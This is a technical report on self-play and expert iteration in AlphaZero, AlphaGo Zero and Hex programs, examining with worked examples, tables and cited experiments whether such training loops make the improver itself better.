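# Self-play and expert iteration: does a better policy become a better improver?

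## The training loop and what is meant by improving the improver

Self-play trains a computer program on experience it generates by playing against a copy of itself or by setting itself tasks. In expert iteration, a closely related method, a slow, strong player that uses a fast, weak player inside it works out good moves, the fast player learns to imitate them, and the loop repeats with the improved fast player. Self-play goes back to Arthur Samuel's checkers program and Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon, and many language models now train in similar loops. These loops can produce strong systems, but it is an open question whether they are a small instance of *recursive self-improvement*, in which a system also becomes better at producing further improvements, or just an efficient way to run one fixed learning program.

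The best-known case is DeepMind's AlphaZero. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave the program only the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and it went from random play to a superhuman level in each within 24 hours. Given a position, a neural network suggests likely moves and estimates the result. A search program uses that output to look ahead and find better moves than the network gives alone. AlphaZero plays many games against itself using this search, then trains the network to predict the search's choices and the games' results.

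Training on the search's moves makes the network better, and a better network makes the search better, because the search relies on the network for guidance. But the training program's code stays the same throughout training. Silver and colleagues wrote the search procedure and the loss function (the formula that measures the network's error) beforehand, and only the setting that controls exploration differed among the three games.

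The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the loop of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, as seven lines of pseudocode. The search that picks the moves uses the variable that holds the network, and training overwrites that variable in the last line. Only that variable and a store of recent games change from one pass to the next. The textbook calls this training "triply recursive" because the program uses its own code to improve the player over many tournaments, to play both sides of each game, and to model the opponent inside the search. A program can be recursive in this programming sense without getting better at making improvements.

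The stronger sense comes from an argument that the British statistician I. J. Good made in 1965. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). The argument requires the skill being improved to be the same skill that does the improving. In AlphaZero the two are not obviously the same, since playing chess is different from designing chess programs, but they are not entirely separate either, because the current chess player is part of the process that produces the next one.

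### A game with five stones

A toy game is enough to show the whole training loop. Two players face a pile of up to five stones and take turns removing one or two. Whoever takes the last stone wins.

A *policy* maps each situation to a move. For this game it can be a table with one row per pile size, while in AlphaZero it is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Suppose we start with a poor policy that always takes one stone. The *reward* is the score for the outcome, here 1 for winning by taking the last stone and 0 for losing.

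A *search* tries out moves before choosing one. The crude search in this example tries two moves from each pile, taking one stone or taking two. After each, the current table finishes the game by self-play, choosing the moves for both sides. If only one move wins, the search picks it. If both win or both lose, it keeps the table's old move. The chosen move is the *target*, and *training on targets* means changing the policy so that it gives the target next time, which for a table means copying the target into it.

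| Stones on the pile | Starting policy takes | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With four stones, the search in the first round picks "take two". That leaves two stones, the silly table takes one of them for the opponent, and the search wins by taking the last. Against a competent opponent, who would take both, this is a blunder. The starting policy had the row for four stones right by accident, so the first round made it worse. But the first round also corrects the row for two stones. In the second round, the opponent's side therefore takes both, "take two" loses, and the search switches to "take one", which is right. The row for five stones isn't corrected until the third round, because the search can find its correct answer only once the row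 for four is correct.

After three rounds the table is perfect. The row for three stones doesn't matter, because that position is lost whatever move one makes. A fourth round changes nothing, so the loop has reached a *plateau*, where further rounds bring little or no gain. The search procedure stayed the same throughout, but its answers for four and five stones went from wrong to right.

The name expert iteration comes from *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017), which calls the search the expert and the network the apprentice. According to the paper, the speed of learning depends on how far the expert outplays the apprentice and how much of that gap the apprentice closes in training. The expert's lead therefore limits how much the apprentice can improve in one round. Copying the search results into a table closes the gap completely.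 A network has a harder task because it must generalize from the searched positions to ones it has never seen, but this ability makes it useful, since no table could hold every position in Go.

### One round and the four parts of the improver

One round of any such loop has this form:

> new policy = *L*(old policy, data from *T*, *J* and *P*)

The *teacher*, *T*, produces the training targets. It is usually the current policy strengthened by search, repeated sampling or checking. The *judge*, *J*, determines which moves or answers are good. In chess, the judge is the rules of the game, and for a language model it may be a proof checker, a reference answer or another model. The *problem source*, *P*, determines which positions, questions or tasks the system trains on. The *learning rule*, *L*, turns the data into new weights. It includes the loss function, the optimizer (the method for adjusting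 the weights), the network design and the settings.

In the stone game, *P* is the list of piles from one to five, *J* is the rule about the last stone, *T* is the search that uses the current table, and *L* is copying. AlphaZero differs in scale and in where its problems come from. It trains on positions from its own games, so the positions change as the player gets stronger. *Learning to Play* credits much of the speed of self-play to this change, because the examples run from easy to hard without anyone sorting them.

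Together the four parts make up the *improver*, everything that turns the current version of a system into the next one. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving AI agents, similarly defines the improver as the mechanism "responsible for proposing, evaluating, selecting, and applying candidate modifications". The teacher proposes modifications, the judge evaluates and selects them, and the learning rule applies them. The problem source fits this definition less well, because the survey counts tasks and curricula as part of the environment. This report includes it in the improver because some systems write their own training problems, and better problems can speed up learning just as better targets can.

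Liu and colleagues also give a formula for one step, X(k+1) = I(k)(X(k); Φ(k)), where X is whatever the step modifies, Φ is the feedback, I is the improver, and k counts versions. The improver is also indexed by k, so it can change from step to step but doesn't have to. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, makes this change explicit with one equation for how the improver updates the learner and another for how the system revises the improver. When the second equation returns the same improver every time, the result is called fixed-process learning.

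Whether AlphaZero's improver changes during training depends on what *T* means in the formula. The old policy appears explicitly, as the thing that *L* updates, and implicitly, inside *T*. If *T* means only the search procedure, it is constant, but if it includes the current network, it changes every round.

### Three questions to put to any loop

One can often tell whether any part of the improver changes by reading the code and seeing what the system carries from one round to the next. This is worth checking first, because good results don't settle the question. A fixed procedure can keep producing better versions of a system "without anything recursive happening" (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*). Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, point out that a loop with a fixed improver can still end with a better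 system, show gains that build up from round to round, and succeed again when rerun from scratch.

Even if some part of the improver changes, the new version may not get more out of the same starting system and budget. A system that rewrites its own training code can easily make that code worse. The *swap test* checks this directly by applying an earlier and a later improver to the same starting system, with the same budget, and comparing the results. Chen and colleagues add that the comparison should use tasks that played no part in choosing the successors, and a grader that does not share the errors of the judge inside the loop. They write g(s, I) for the expected gain when improver I works on system s. The later improver is better at improving s if g(s, later) > g(s, earlier).

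*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) puts the same idea in terms of work. "Positive recursive gain" occurs when a system helps make its successor, and the successor then needs less work for an improvement of similar size or gets a bigger improvement from the same resources. The comparison has to hold either the size of the improvement or the resources fixed.

A swap test is needed because the improver isn't necessarily getting better when each round of training brings a bigger gain than the last. Chen and colleagues show this with an example. Suppose a system can be in state A or state B, and both score zero on the benchmark. Any improver gains 0.1 from A and 0.8 from B. If a run applies its early improver to A and its late improver to B, the late improver's gain is 0.7 larger, even though the choice of improver made no difference.

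Shrinking gains can also be misleading, because gains shrink as a system nears the best possible score even if the improver is getting better. In an ordinary run, the system and its improver change together, so the late improver is never applied to the early system. More runs of the same kind may not help, so experimenters have to deliberately pair improvers with systems from different stages of training.

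The *frozen-improver control* is a related experiment that people sometimes mistake for the same one. It compares an ordinary run with a run in which the improver, or one named part of it, stays at its first version. In the stone game, one could freeze the teacher by having the search always finish its games with the original take-one table. Every round would then produce the same targets as the first, and the rows for four and five stones would never be corrected, while the ordinary loop corrects both by the third round. This is good evidence that updating the teacher helps over the whole run. It is weaker evidence that a late improver beats an early one from the same start, because the two runs diverge after the first round and their improvers then work on different systems.

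*Compounding* means that the gains from successive improvers get larger over the rounds. Good's explosion needs something like it, but a single swap test cannot show it, even if the result favours the later improver. Chen and colleagues would require repeated swap tests over a stated number of rounds, with a record of the total resources used. Sunehag's weaker criterion for recursive self-improvement requires only positive recursive gain in generation after generation, so a loop whose gains stay positive but keep shrinking could meet it without ever producing an explosion.

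The speed of progress over calendar time is a poor guide to whether the improver is getting better. Sunehag points out that progress can accelerate even while comparable advances take more and more work, as long as the resources devoted to that work grow fast enough. A laboratory that doubles its computing power every year may well see its models improve faster and faster while using the same improver.

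### Where to draw the line around the improver

The stone game also allows a swap test, in which a fresh table that always removes one stone gets a single round of training from one of two searches. Both searches try the same number of moves, but one finishes its games with the original table and the other with the table from the end of round two. Training with the first search leaves the fresh table wrong for four stones and for five, while training with the second makes it perfect.

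People who agree on every fact about the experiment can still disagree about whether the second run had a better improver, because they define the improver differently. If the improver is only the search procedure, both runs used the same one, and the second run had a better table to work with. If the improver also includes the table inside the search, the second run had a better improver, because the search and table together are the teacher, and its table was better.

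Papers differ on where the learner ends and the improver begins. Han and colleagues go by function: "The learner-improver boundary follows the use of a component". Their example is a world model, a learned simulator of the robot's surroundings, which is part of the learner when the robot uses it to plan its next action and part of the improver when it generates training data. By this standard, AlphaZero's network is part of the learner when it plays a match and part of the improver when it guides a training search, although the weights are the same. But Han and colleagues also say that a system which only accumulates optimizer statistics under an unchanged procedure is executing that procedure, not revising it. A critic could argue much the same about AlphaZero, since its weights change but its search procedure does not.

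Luo and colleagues use "improver" more narrowly, to mean the component that revises the learning procedure. For them, recursion also requires that whatever a system keeps from past improvements makes its next revision better, and that the improver uses its own gains to improve itself again. By this definition, AlphaZero's improver was the people who revised its learning procedure, not any part of the program.

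*Gödel Agent* (2024) distinguishes agents whose policy changes under a fixed learning algorithm from a self-referential agent that updates both its policy and its learning algorithm. AlphaZero is the first kind, because its training cannot change its learning algorithm (the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky would call that level "protected").

Sunehag lets people choose their own boundary, but asks them to fix it before they compare systems and then keep to it. The chess examples in *From Grind to Grasp* show how much can depend on the choice. Many chess engines consult an endgame table, a stored list of results for positions with few pieces left. Consulting the table is one task, building it is another, and writing a better program for building such tables is a third. Only the third makes the engine easier to improve. AlphaZero's loop is hard to place among these tasks. Its network helps produce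 better training data, which is more than consulting a table, but the loop doesn't change the program that produces the data, which people wrote.

Researchers can still run the experiment. Under Han and colleagues' rules for a fair comparison, both learners start with the same policy and memory, while the improver's update code and parameters are swapped along with it. If a component serves both roles, the experimenters have to specify which function they are replacing. For a network that both plays and teaches, they make two copies. One copy does the learning and starts from the same weights in both runs. The other is used inside the search and comes from an early round in one run and a late round in the other.

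## Expert iteration in the game of Hex

Anthony and colleagues tested expert iteration on Hex, a board game whose simple rules make the whole loop easy to follow. They used a diamond-shaped board of 9×9 hexagonal cells. Black and White take turns placing a stone on any empty cell, and stones never move. Black wins by connecting the top edge to the bottom, and White wins by connecting the left edge to the right. A full board always contains exactly one of these connections, so a draw is impossible, and a computer can finish a game with random moves and find the winner very quickly.

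### Plain tree search

The first expert was *Monte Carlo tree search*, which evaluates moves by playing out many games from the current position. Each game, called a simulation, starts with moves that have looked promising so far. When a simulation reaches a new position, the search adds it to a tree of stored positions and, in the simplest version, finishes the game with random moves. It then records the result for every stored move played in that simulation. After 10,000 simulations, it plays the move it has tried most often.

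The search has to decide how to spread its simulations. A standard rule, UCT, picks the move *a* in position *s* with the highest value of

> UCT(s, a) = r(s, a) / n(s, a) + c √( ln n(s) / n(s, a) )

Here n(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, r(s, a) is the number of those simulations that ended in a win, n(s) is the number of visits to the position, and c is a constant. The first term is the move's win rate so far. The second is large for moves the search has rarely tried, which helps keep it from abandoning a good move after a few unlucky simulations.

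An empty 9×9 board has 81 possible moves. Spread evenly, 10,000 simulations would give each move about 120 games, which isn't much for judging everything that could follow. The search can look deep only by neglecting most moves, but it starts with no information about which ones to neglect. Its counts also apply only to positions in the tree, so they don't help with other positions. A neural network can help with both problems.

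### The loop, line by line

Algorithm 1 in the paper goes like this, with the notation simplified:

```
1  apprentice = initial_policy()
2  expert = build_expert(apprentice)
3  for each round:
4      positions = sample_self_play(apprentice)
5      data = each position, with a target from expert
6      apprentice = train_policy(data)
7      expert = build_expert(apprentice)
```

Line 1 creates a fast player, the apprentice, and line 2 builds a slow, strong player, the expert, from it. In line 4, the apprentice plays games against itself to generate positions. The researchers kept only one position per game because positions from the same game are similar, so the network learns less from them. In line 5, the expert searches each position and records the result. Line 6 trains the network to reproduce these results without searching, and line 7 puts the new network inside the search.

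Of the improver's four parts, line 4 is the problem source, line 5 is the teacher, and line 6 is the learning rule. The judge is the rule that a player wins by connecting their two edges of the board, which decides the winner of every simulation. As with AlphaZero's search, the code of `build_expert` stays the same in every round, but it receives a different network each time.

The batch version of the algorithm throws away the old data after each round, as in the listing. The online version makes smaller batches and keeps data from earlier rounds.

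### What the network copies

The simplest training target is the move that the search chose. Anthony and colleagues also tried a visit-count target, which is the share of simulations that the search gave to each move. Suppose the search gives 4,900 of its 10,000 simulations to one move, 4,800 to a second and the remaining 300 to all the others. A chosen-move target assigns 1 to the first move and 0 to the second, even though they received almost the same number of simulations, while a visit-count target assigns them 0.49 and 0.48.

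Training on visit counts penalizes the network lightly for confusing two moves of nearly equal merit and heavily for missing the only good move. The network can therefore give up some accuracy where a mistake matters little and gain some where a mistake loses the game. Networks trained on either kind of target failed to predict the search's choice in just under half of positions, but the network trained on visit counts was 50 ± 13 Elo stronger. Elo is a rating scale on which a 400-point lead means expected odds of ten to one.

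Lower-ranked moves also matter for the next round, because the next search will use the network's rating of every legal move, including those the current expert never plays. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) describes the chosen action as recording only the final decision, while the distribution over moves preserves how much support each alternative had.

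### How much the network helps the search

To build the new expert, Anthony and colleagues added a bonus to the search rule:

> UCT(s, a) + w · π̂(a | s) / (n(s, a) + 1)

The term π̂(a | s) is the probability that the network gives to the move, and w is a weight that the researchers chose by experiment. If w is 100, a move with a probability of 0.5 has a bonus of 5 after nine visits, which outweighs any difference in win rates because win rates lie between 0 and 1. A move with a probability of 0.01 has a bonus of only 0.1 after the same number of visits. After 999 visits, the favoured move's bonus has shrunk to 0.05, and the choice depends on the simulation results. The network therefore determines where the search looks first, but the simulation results can then lead it to prefer other moves.

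Search guided by a network that had learned from plain search won 97% of its games against plain search with the same number of simulations. Plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of its games against the original version. A win rate p corresponds to an Elo lead of 400 · log₁₀(p / (1 − p)), so the network added about 600 points and the doubling about 42. The 600-point figure is rough because small changes in a win rate near 100% change the Elo lead a lot. A 96% win rate would give about 550 points, and 98% about 680.

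A reviewer of the conference paper by Anthony and colleagues objected that equal numbers of simulations don't mean equal time, since consulting a network is slow. The network roughly halved the search speed. But if doubling the simulations is worth only 42 points, giving plain search twice as many would cut the network's lead from about 600 points to about 560, which is still a 96% win rate. The extra computing time therefore explains only a small part of the lead.

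The 97% result shows that the second expert plays much better than the first. It is weaker evidence about later rounds, because the first expert was plain search with no network, and replacing a good network with a slightly better one could help much less. The match also compares two teachers, whereas a swap test would compare their students.

### The expert's lead and the share recovered

If an expert leads its apprentice by 200 points and training recovers half of that lead, the apprentice gains 100 points in that round. Visit-count targets, more data and a larger network all raise the share recovered. A longer search widens the lead but requires more computation for every target. Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Gradient Search*, point out that a very slow expert can be less efficient than a weaker, faster one run for more rounds.

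The Hex results give a rough idea of both quantities early in training. After several batches of training on plain search's moves, the network won 87 of 162 games against plain search, so it had recovered practically the whole lead and had little left to gain from that teacher. If the network was about as strong as plain search, and guided search was about 600 points stronger than plain search, rebuilding the expert in line 7 created a new lead of roughly 600 points. This is why the loop can keep going after an ordinary imitator would have stopped.

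This lead shrinks during training. The 2019 paper describes a search that adjusts a copy of the network as it runs, instead of building a tree, and uses it as the expert in 9×9 Hex. With 800 simulations a move, this search led the bare network by 466 points early in training, 198 about halfway through and 166 at the end. Ordinary tree search guided by the same networks led by 481, 244 and 171. Search added less as the network learned more of what a short search could find.

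These figures don't show that the late expert was a worse teacher, because it was compared with a much better student. Playing strength in 9×9 Hex also has a ceiling, since computers have already worked out a winning strategy from the opening position. Each pair of players also started from every possible first move, with both colours. Many of those openings nearly decide the game, which brings the ratings closer together.

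### Taking out the improvement step

Without line 7, the online version of expert iteration becomes an older method called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, designed it for a common problem in imitation. A learner that has seen only the positions an expert reaches will eventually make a mistake and land in a position the expert would never have reached, where it is likely to make more mistakes. If it errs with probability ε at each step on the expert's own positions, the number of mistakes over T steps can grow as fast as T²ε.

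DAgger lets the learner act, asks the expert what it would have done in each position the learner reached, and adds the answers to the data. The learner then trains on everything collected so far, and the process repeats. The positions change as the learner changes, but the expert stays the same. The guarantee that Ross and colleagues prove is relative to this expert:

> J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + u·T·ε_N + O(1)

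J is the expected total cost of a player's mistakes, and ε_N is the error of the best imitator in hindsight, averaged over the positions the learners reached. The constant u is an upper bound on how much a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The formula guarantees that the learner will not be much worse than its expert. The learner could be better, but the method isn't designed to make it so.

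DAgger can therefore serve as a frozen-improver control for expert iteration, since it freezes only the teacher. Anthony and colleagues used it as a first stage. They trained a network on 100,000 positions labelled by plain search, then added three more batches of 100,000 from the network's own games, labelled by the same search. The extra batches made the network 120 Elo stronger. More data and better-chosen positions both contributed, but the experiment can't separate their effects. This was the network that won 87 of 162 games (54%) against its teacher, a result too close to even to show that it had become stronger than the teacher.

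With line 7 restored, the results were quite different. In the longer runs, later apprentices, playing without search, comfortably beat the full search of earlier experts. That is hard to explain if the apprentices were only approaching a fixed teacher. But the researchers didn't continue both DAgger and expert iteration from the same network with the same amount of computing. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that updating the teacher mattered, but they don't show how much.

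The researchers also changed `build_expert` once during the longest run. When the data had grown to about 550,000 positions, they added a second network output that estimates who is winning, and the search started to use it. The expert improved substantially, and a run with the addition clearly outperformed one without it. The loop supplied the data for the new output but could not have added that output on its own.

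*HexIt* (Narayanan and Persson, 2026) reports a more recent experiment that comes closer to a matched control. Its policy cuts solid shapes into six-sided blocks for engineering simulations, rather than playing the board game. In each round, the policy attempts thousands of training shapes, stores the best solutions in an archive, and trains on them. The control started from the policy after round one and did the same amount of training as the ordinary run in rounds two to five, but on the round-one archive. Its validation score rose from 0.533 to 0.540, while the ordinary run reached 0.574.

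Extra training on old solutions evidently did little, but the control had only one run, and the 95% interval for the difference between the two final scores just includes zero. The control also stopped searching for solutions. Continuing to search with the round-one policy would probably have found some new ones, so the result is more direct evidence that new solutions help than that a better policy helps find them.

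A teacher that never improves can still improve a student a lot if it starts out much stronger. Molfetta and colleagues trained language models on records from board-game search programs that stayed fixed throughout. One small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, raised its win rate from 15% to 45% in games it had not trained on, and its average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1 to 36.6.

### REINFORCE, MoHex and weaker teachers

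Anthony and colleagues also compared expert iteration with REINFORCE, a method that makes moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely, without any search. Both methods started from the DAgger network and used the same network design. The batch version of expert iteration ran for three rounds of 243,000 moves each. One online version made 24,300 moves a round and trained on the latest 243,000. The other kept all its data and grew the dataset by 10% a round. All three versions learned stronger policies faster than REINFORCE, and the online versions did best.

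The researchers' blog post, *Learning From Scratch by Thinking Fast and Slow*, explains the result by noting that tree search recommends a move only if it survives many possible replies, whereas plain self-play rewards a move for beating one opponent, the current network, which may have odd weaknesses. This is a good reason to prefer search as a teacher, but the comparison with REINFORCE doesn't isolate the effect of updating that teacher, because REINFORCE has no search that could be held fixed. A reviewer asked how strong the search would be when using each method's network. That would have been more informative about the improver, but the published comparison measures the networks on their own.

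The final player faced MoHex 1.0, a champion program with hand-written routines for proving that certain moves are inferior. With 10,000 simulations a move on both sides, the trained player won 75.3% of games. It won 59.3% when MoHex had 100,000 simulations a move, and 55.6% when MoHex had four seconds a move and its endgame solver switched on. The player was still improving when training ended. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind developed independently, used much the same loop to reach superhuman strength in Go.

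The 2019 paper by Anthony and colleagues comes closer than these matches to showing how much a better expert helps the network it trains. They ran the loop with three different searches as the expert: ordinary tree search, the search that adjusts its network, and a simpler search that neither builds a tree nor adjusts the network. When all three used the same network, the adjusting search was on average about 65 Elo stronger than the simple one and about 20 Elo weaker than tree search. The networks trained by the three searches ranked in the same order of strength, and the paper reports that the differences between them had built up over the rounds.

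In matches against MoHex 2.0, a later version, the player trained with the adjusting search won 375 games to 273, a lead of 55 points. The one trained with the simple search lost 540 to 108, which puts it 280 points behind MoHex. The two players were therefore about 335 points apart, several times the 65-point difference between their searches when both use the same network. The searches the players used in the matches account for part of that gap, but not most of it.

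In Hex, a stronger expert produces a stronger apprentice, and small differences between experts accumulate. But the differences between these experts came from code that people wrote. Neither Hex paper runs a swap test between an early and a late network inside the same search, so they don't measure how much the loop improves its own expert.

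## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero on full-size Go, which has a 19×19 board and up to 362 possible moves, and ran the loop for weeks. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes the program. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2018) gives the final results for AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero. Both programs use the same search and loss function.

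### One network with two outputs

The network takes a position *s* and outputs (p, v) = f(s). The policy, p, gives a probability for every move. The value, v, predicts the result for the player whose turn it is, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

The value output replaces the random games that plain tree search uses to judge a new position. The rule for choosing moves inside a simulation is also different. It picks the move with the highest value of

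> Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average value of the simulations that have gone through the move, P(s, a) is the network's probability for it, and N(s, a) is its number of visits. The sum runs over all moves *b* in the position, and c is a constant. When the simulation reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the search averages that value into Q for every move on the path. If the game is over, the search uses the game's result instead of the network's evaluation.

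The Hex program added the network's probability as a bonus to an ordinary exploration term. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero instead multiply the whole exploration term by that probability, so the search may never visit a move to which the network gives a very low probability. To reduce this risk, both programs mix random noise into the probabilities at the start of each training search. In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move, and AlphaZero ran 800.

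Each position in a training game gets two targets. The policy target, π, is the share of visits that the search gave to each move. The value target, z, is the final result of the game: 1 if the player to move went on to win, −1 if that player lost, and in AlphaZero 0 for a draw. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce

> loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the result. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's visit shares. The third keeps the weights small, which makes the network less likely to memorize its training games. The constant k is small.

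### One position, with invented numbers

In an invented example, a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The constant c is 1, and the search runs only ten simulations. Every simulation through A returns a value of 0.1 and every simulation through B returns 0.4, though in a real search these values would vary. A move's average value is 0 until its first visit.

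The first two simulations go to A, the network's favourite. By then A's total has fallen to 0.38 while B's has risen to 0.42, so the third simulation tries B and finds that it is better than A. After nine simulations the search has these figures:

| Move | Network's probability | Visits | Average value | Exploration term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 × 3 / 4 = 0.45 | 0.55 |
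| B | 0.3 | 6 | 0.4 | 0.3 × 3 / 7 = 0.13 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 × 3 / 1 = 0.30 | 0.30 |

The tenth simulation goes to A, which makes the final visit counts 4, 6 and 0. The policy target is therefore 0.4 for A, 0.6 for B and 0 for C. B now has a higher probability than A, although the network originally gave A twice the probability of B.

Early in a training game, the program picks its move at random in proportion to the visits. Suppose it plays B and eventually wins, so z is 1. If the network's value for the position was 0.1, the value term of the loss is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The policy term is −(0.4 ln 0.6 + 0.6 ln 0.3) = 0.93, for a total of 1.74 without the weight penalty. If training then moves the network's probabilities to 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05 and its value to 0.2, the total falls to 1.40.

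A single result is weak evidence about how good a position is, since a player might have lost through a blunder 50 moves later. But the squared error over many similar positions is smallest when v equals their average result, so good and bad luck tend to cancel out.

If the program searches the same position again, and A and B still return 0.1 and 0.4, B gets its first visit in the second simulation instead of the third. The ten visits are split 3, 7 and 0, and the target for B rises from 0.6 to 0.7. This increase comes entirely from the network's new probabilities. In real training the returned values would change too, because training also updates the value output.

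### "Policy improvement" and "policy evaluation"

Silver and colleagues call the search a "policy improvement operator". The term comes from policy iteration, a classic algorithm that alternates between *policy evaluation*, which estimates how well the current policy does from each situation, and *policy improvement*, which uses those estimates to choose better actions. In AlphaGo Zero, the search is the improvement step. The games that the searching player plays against itself are the evaluation step, because their results are samples of how well that player does from each position.

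In the invented example, suppose C is really worth −0.2. Choosing moves with the network's original probabilities gives an average value of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.16. Choosing them with the first search's visit shares gives 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.28. This increase is a policy improvement in the technical sense, which means that the choice of moves is better, not that the search is.

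Search usually chooses better moves than the network alone because it evaluates the positions that follow a move, where a threat or a capture may be easier to see. It also averages many evaluations. In their preprint on AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues point out that a neural network makes spurious errors, which tend to cancel when averaged over a large part of the tree. The alpha-beta search of traditional chess programs instead assumes the best play for both sides, which can carry the largest error back to the choice of move.

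Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, give a more exact account. They show that the visit shares approximate the distribution y that maximizes

> Σ Q(a) y(a) − λ · KL(p, y), with λ = c√N / (number of moves + N)

KL(p, y) measures how far y departs from the network's probabilities, and N is the total number of visits. The search therefore favors moves with high values but is penalized for departing from the network's probabilities, and the penalty shrinks as the number of simulations grows. In the three-move example, λ is 0.24 after ten simulations and would be about 0.035 after 800. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) describes the exact solution as essentially the policy that makes every move's total in the selection formula equal. The totals for A and B in the table, 0.55 and 0.53, are already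 close.

Search isn't guaranteed to improve the policy and can make it worse. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample with three moves worth 0, 0 and 1, to which the network gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Playing by those probabilities scores 0.2 on average. A search with two simulations that tries only the two most likely moves, and then plays the better one, scores 0 because it never tries the only good move.

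AlphaZero can fail in this way when it has too few simulations to visit every move, although Danihelka and colleagues note that it works well with many. Their replacement randomly samples moves to try, using the network's probabilities, and provably does at least as well as the network if the search values the moves correctly. That condition matters for any version of the search because a value output that consistently misjudges certain positions can lead the search to choose a bad move.

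### Three days and forty days of training

AlphaGo Zero's first run started from random play and lasted about three days. It generated 4.9 million games and trained a network of 20 residual blocks. After 36 hours, the program overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 after several months of training. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 in a match under the time limits of the Lee Sedol games. AlphaGo Zero ran on a single machine with four of Google's TPU chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

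Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in a collection of human games. It was stronger at first, but the self-play program was beating it within 24 hours. Even at the end, the network trained on human games predicted professional moves better, with 54.3% correct against 49.0% for the self-play network. The comparison is a little like a frozen-teacher control, because the human games never improve, but it can't show how much of the self-play program's advantage came from updating the teacher. The training targets also differed, since the human games supplied single moves and the search supplied visit shares.

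A second run used a network with 40 blocks and played 29 million games of self-play in about 40 days. After this training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master used the same learning algorithm and search but started from human games and kept some hand-written features. It had previously beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

Silver and colleagues report that learning progressed smoothly, without the oscillations that earlier research had led people to expect from self-play. Improvement also slowed. According to a post in the Go forum thread *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science*, the three-day program, which started from random play, reached about 4,350 Elo. The 40-day program reached 5,185. If the forum figure is roughly right, the additional 835 points took a network with twice as many blocks and more than ten times as much training time.

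Part of that shape comes from the training schedule, which people chose. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, dropped to a tenth of its value after 400,000 updates and again after 600,000. A smooth curve for overall strength can also hide gaps in what the program has learned. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, surprisingly late in its training.

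### The network with and without its search

After the 40-day run, Silver and colleagues entered the network without search in a tournament as a separate player that always chose its most probable move. The other programs had five seconds per move.

| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

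AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion in 2015 using a search that ran on 176 graphics processors. AlphaGo Zero's bare network, which looks no moves ahead, is rated only 89 Elo points lower, so it should win about 37% of games between them. Forty days of training had therefore made the network nearly as strong without search as the earlier system was with a large one.

At the end of training, AlphaGo Zero's network was still 2,130 Elo points stronger with search than without it. In 9×9 Hex, the lead from search had shrunk to 171 points by the end of training. The Go network probably couldn't learn more of what the search found, because working out how a fight will end depends on the exact position of every stone, and the network does only a fixed amount of calculation for each position.

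The 2,130 points somewhat overstate the teacher's lead during training, when each search took about 0.4 seconds instead of five. The tournament included only the final network, so it can't show whether search was a better teacher with that network than with an early one.

### AlphaZero's results in three games

AlphaZero drops two features of AlphaGo Zero that suit only Go. Rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the rules of Go, so AlphaGo Zero made eight training examples from each position. AlphaZero omits the extra examples because chess pawns move in only one direction. It also predicts the expected result instead of the probability of winning, because chess and shogi games can end in draws.

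Silver and colleagues trained a new network for each of chess, shogi and Go, with 700,000 updates of 4,096 positions each. They used 5,000 TPUs to play the training games and 16 newer ones to update the weights, so nearly all the computing went into running the teacher. They tested the trained networks against Stockfish, a champion chess program; Elmo, a champion shogi program; and the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. Each side had three hours a game, plus 15 seconds for each move.

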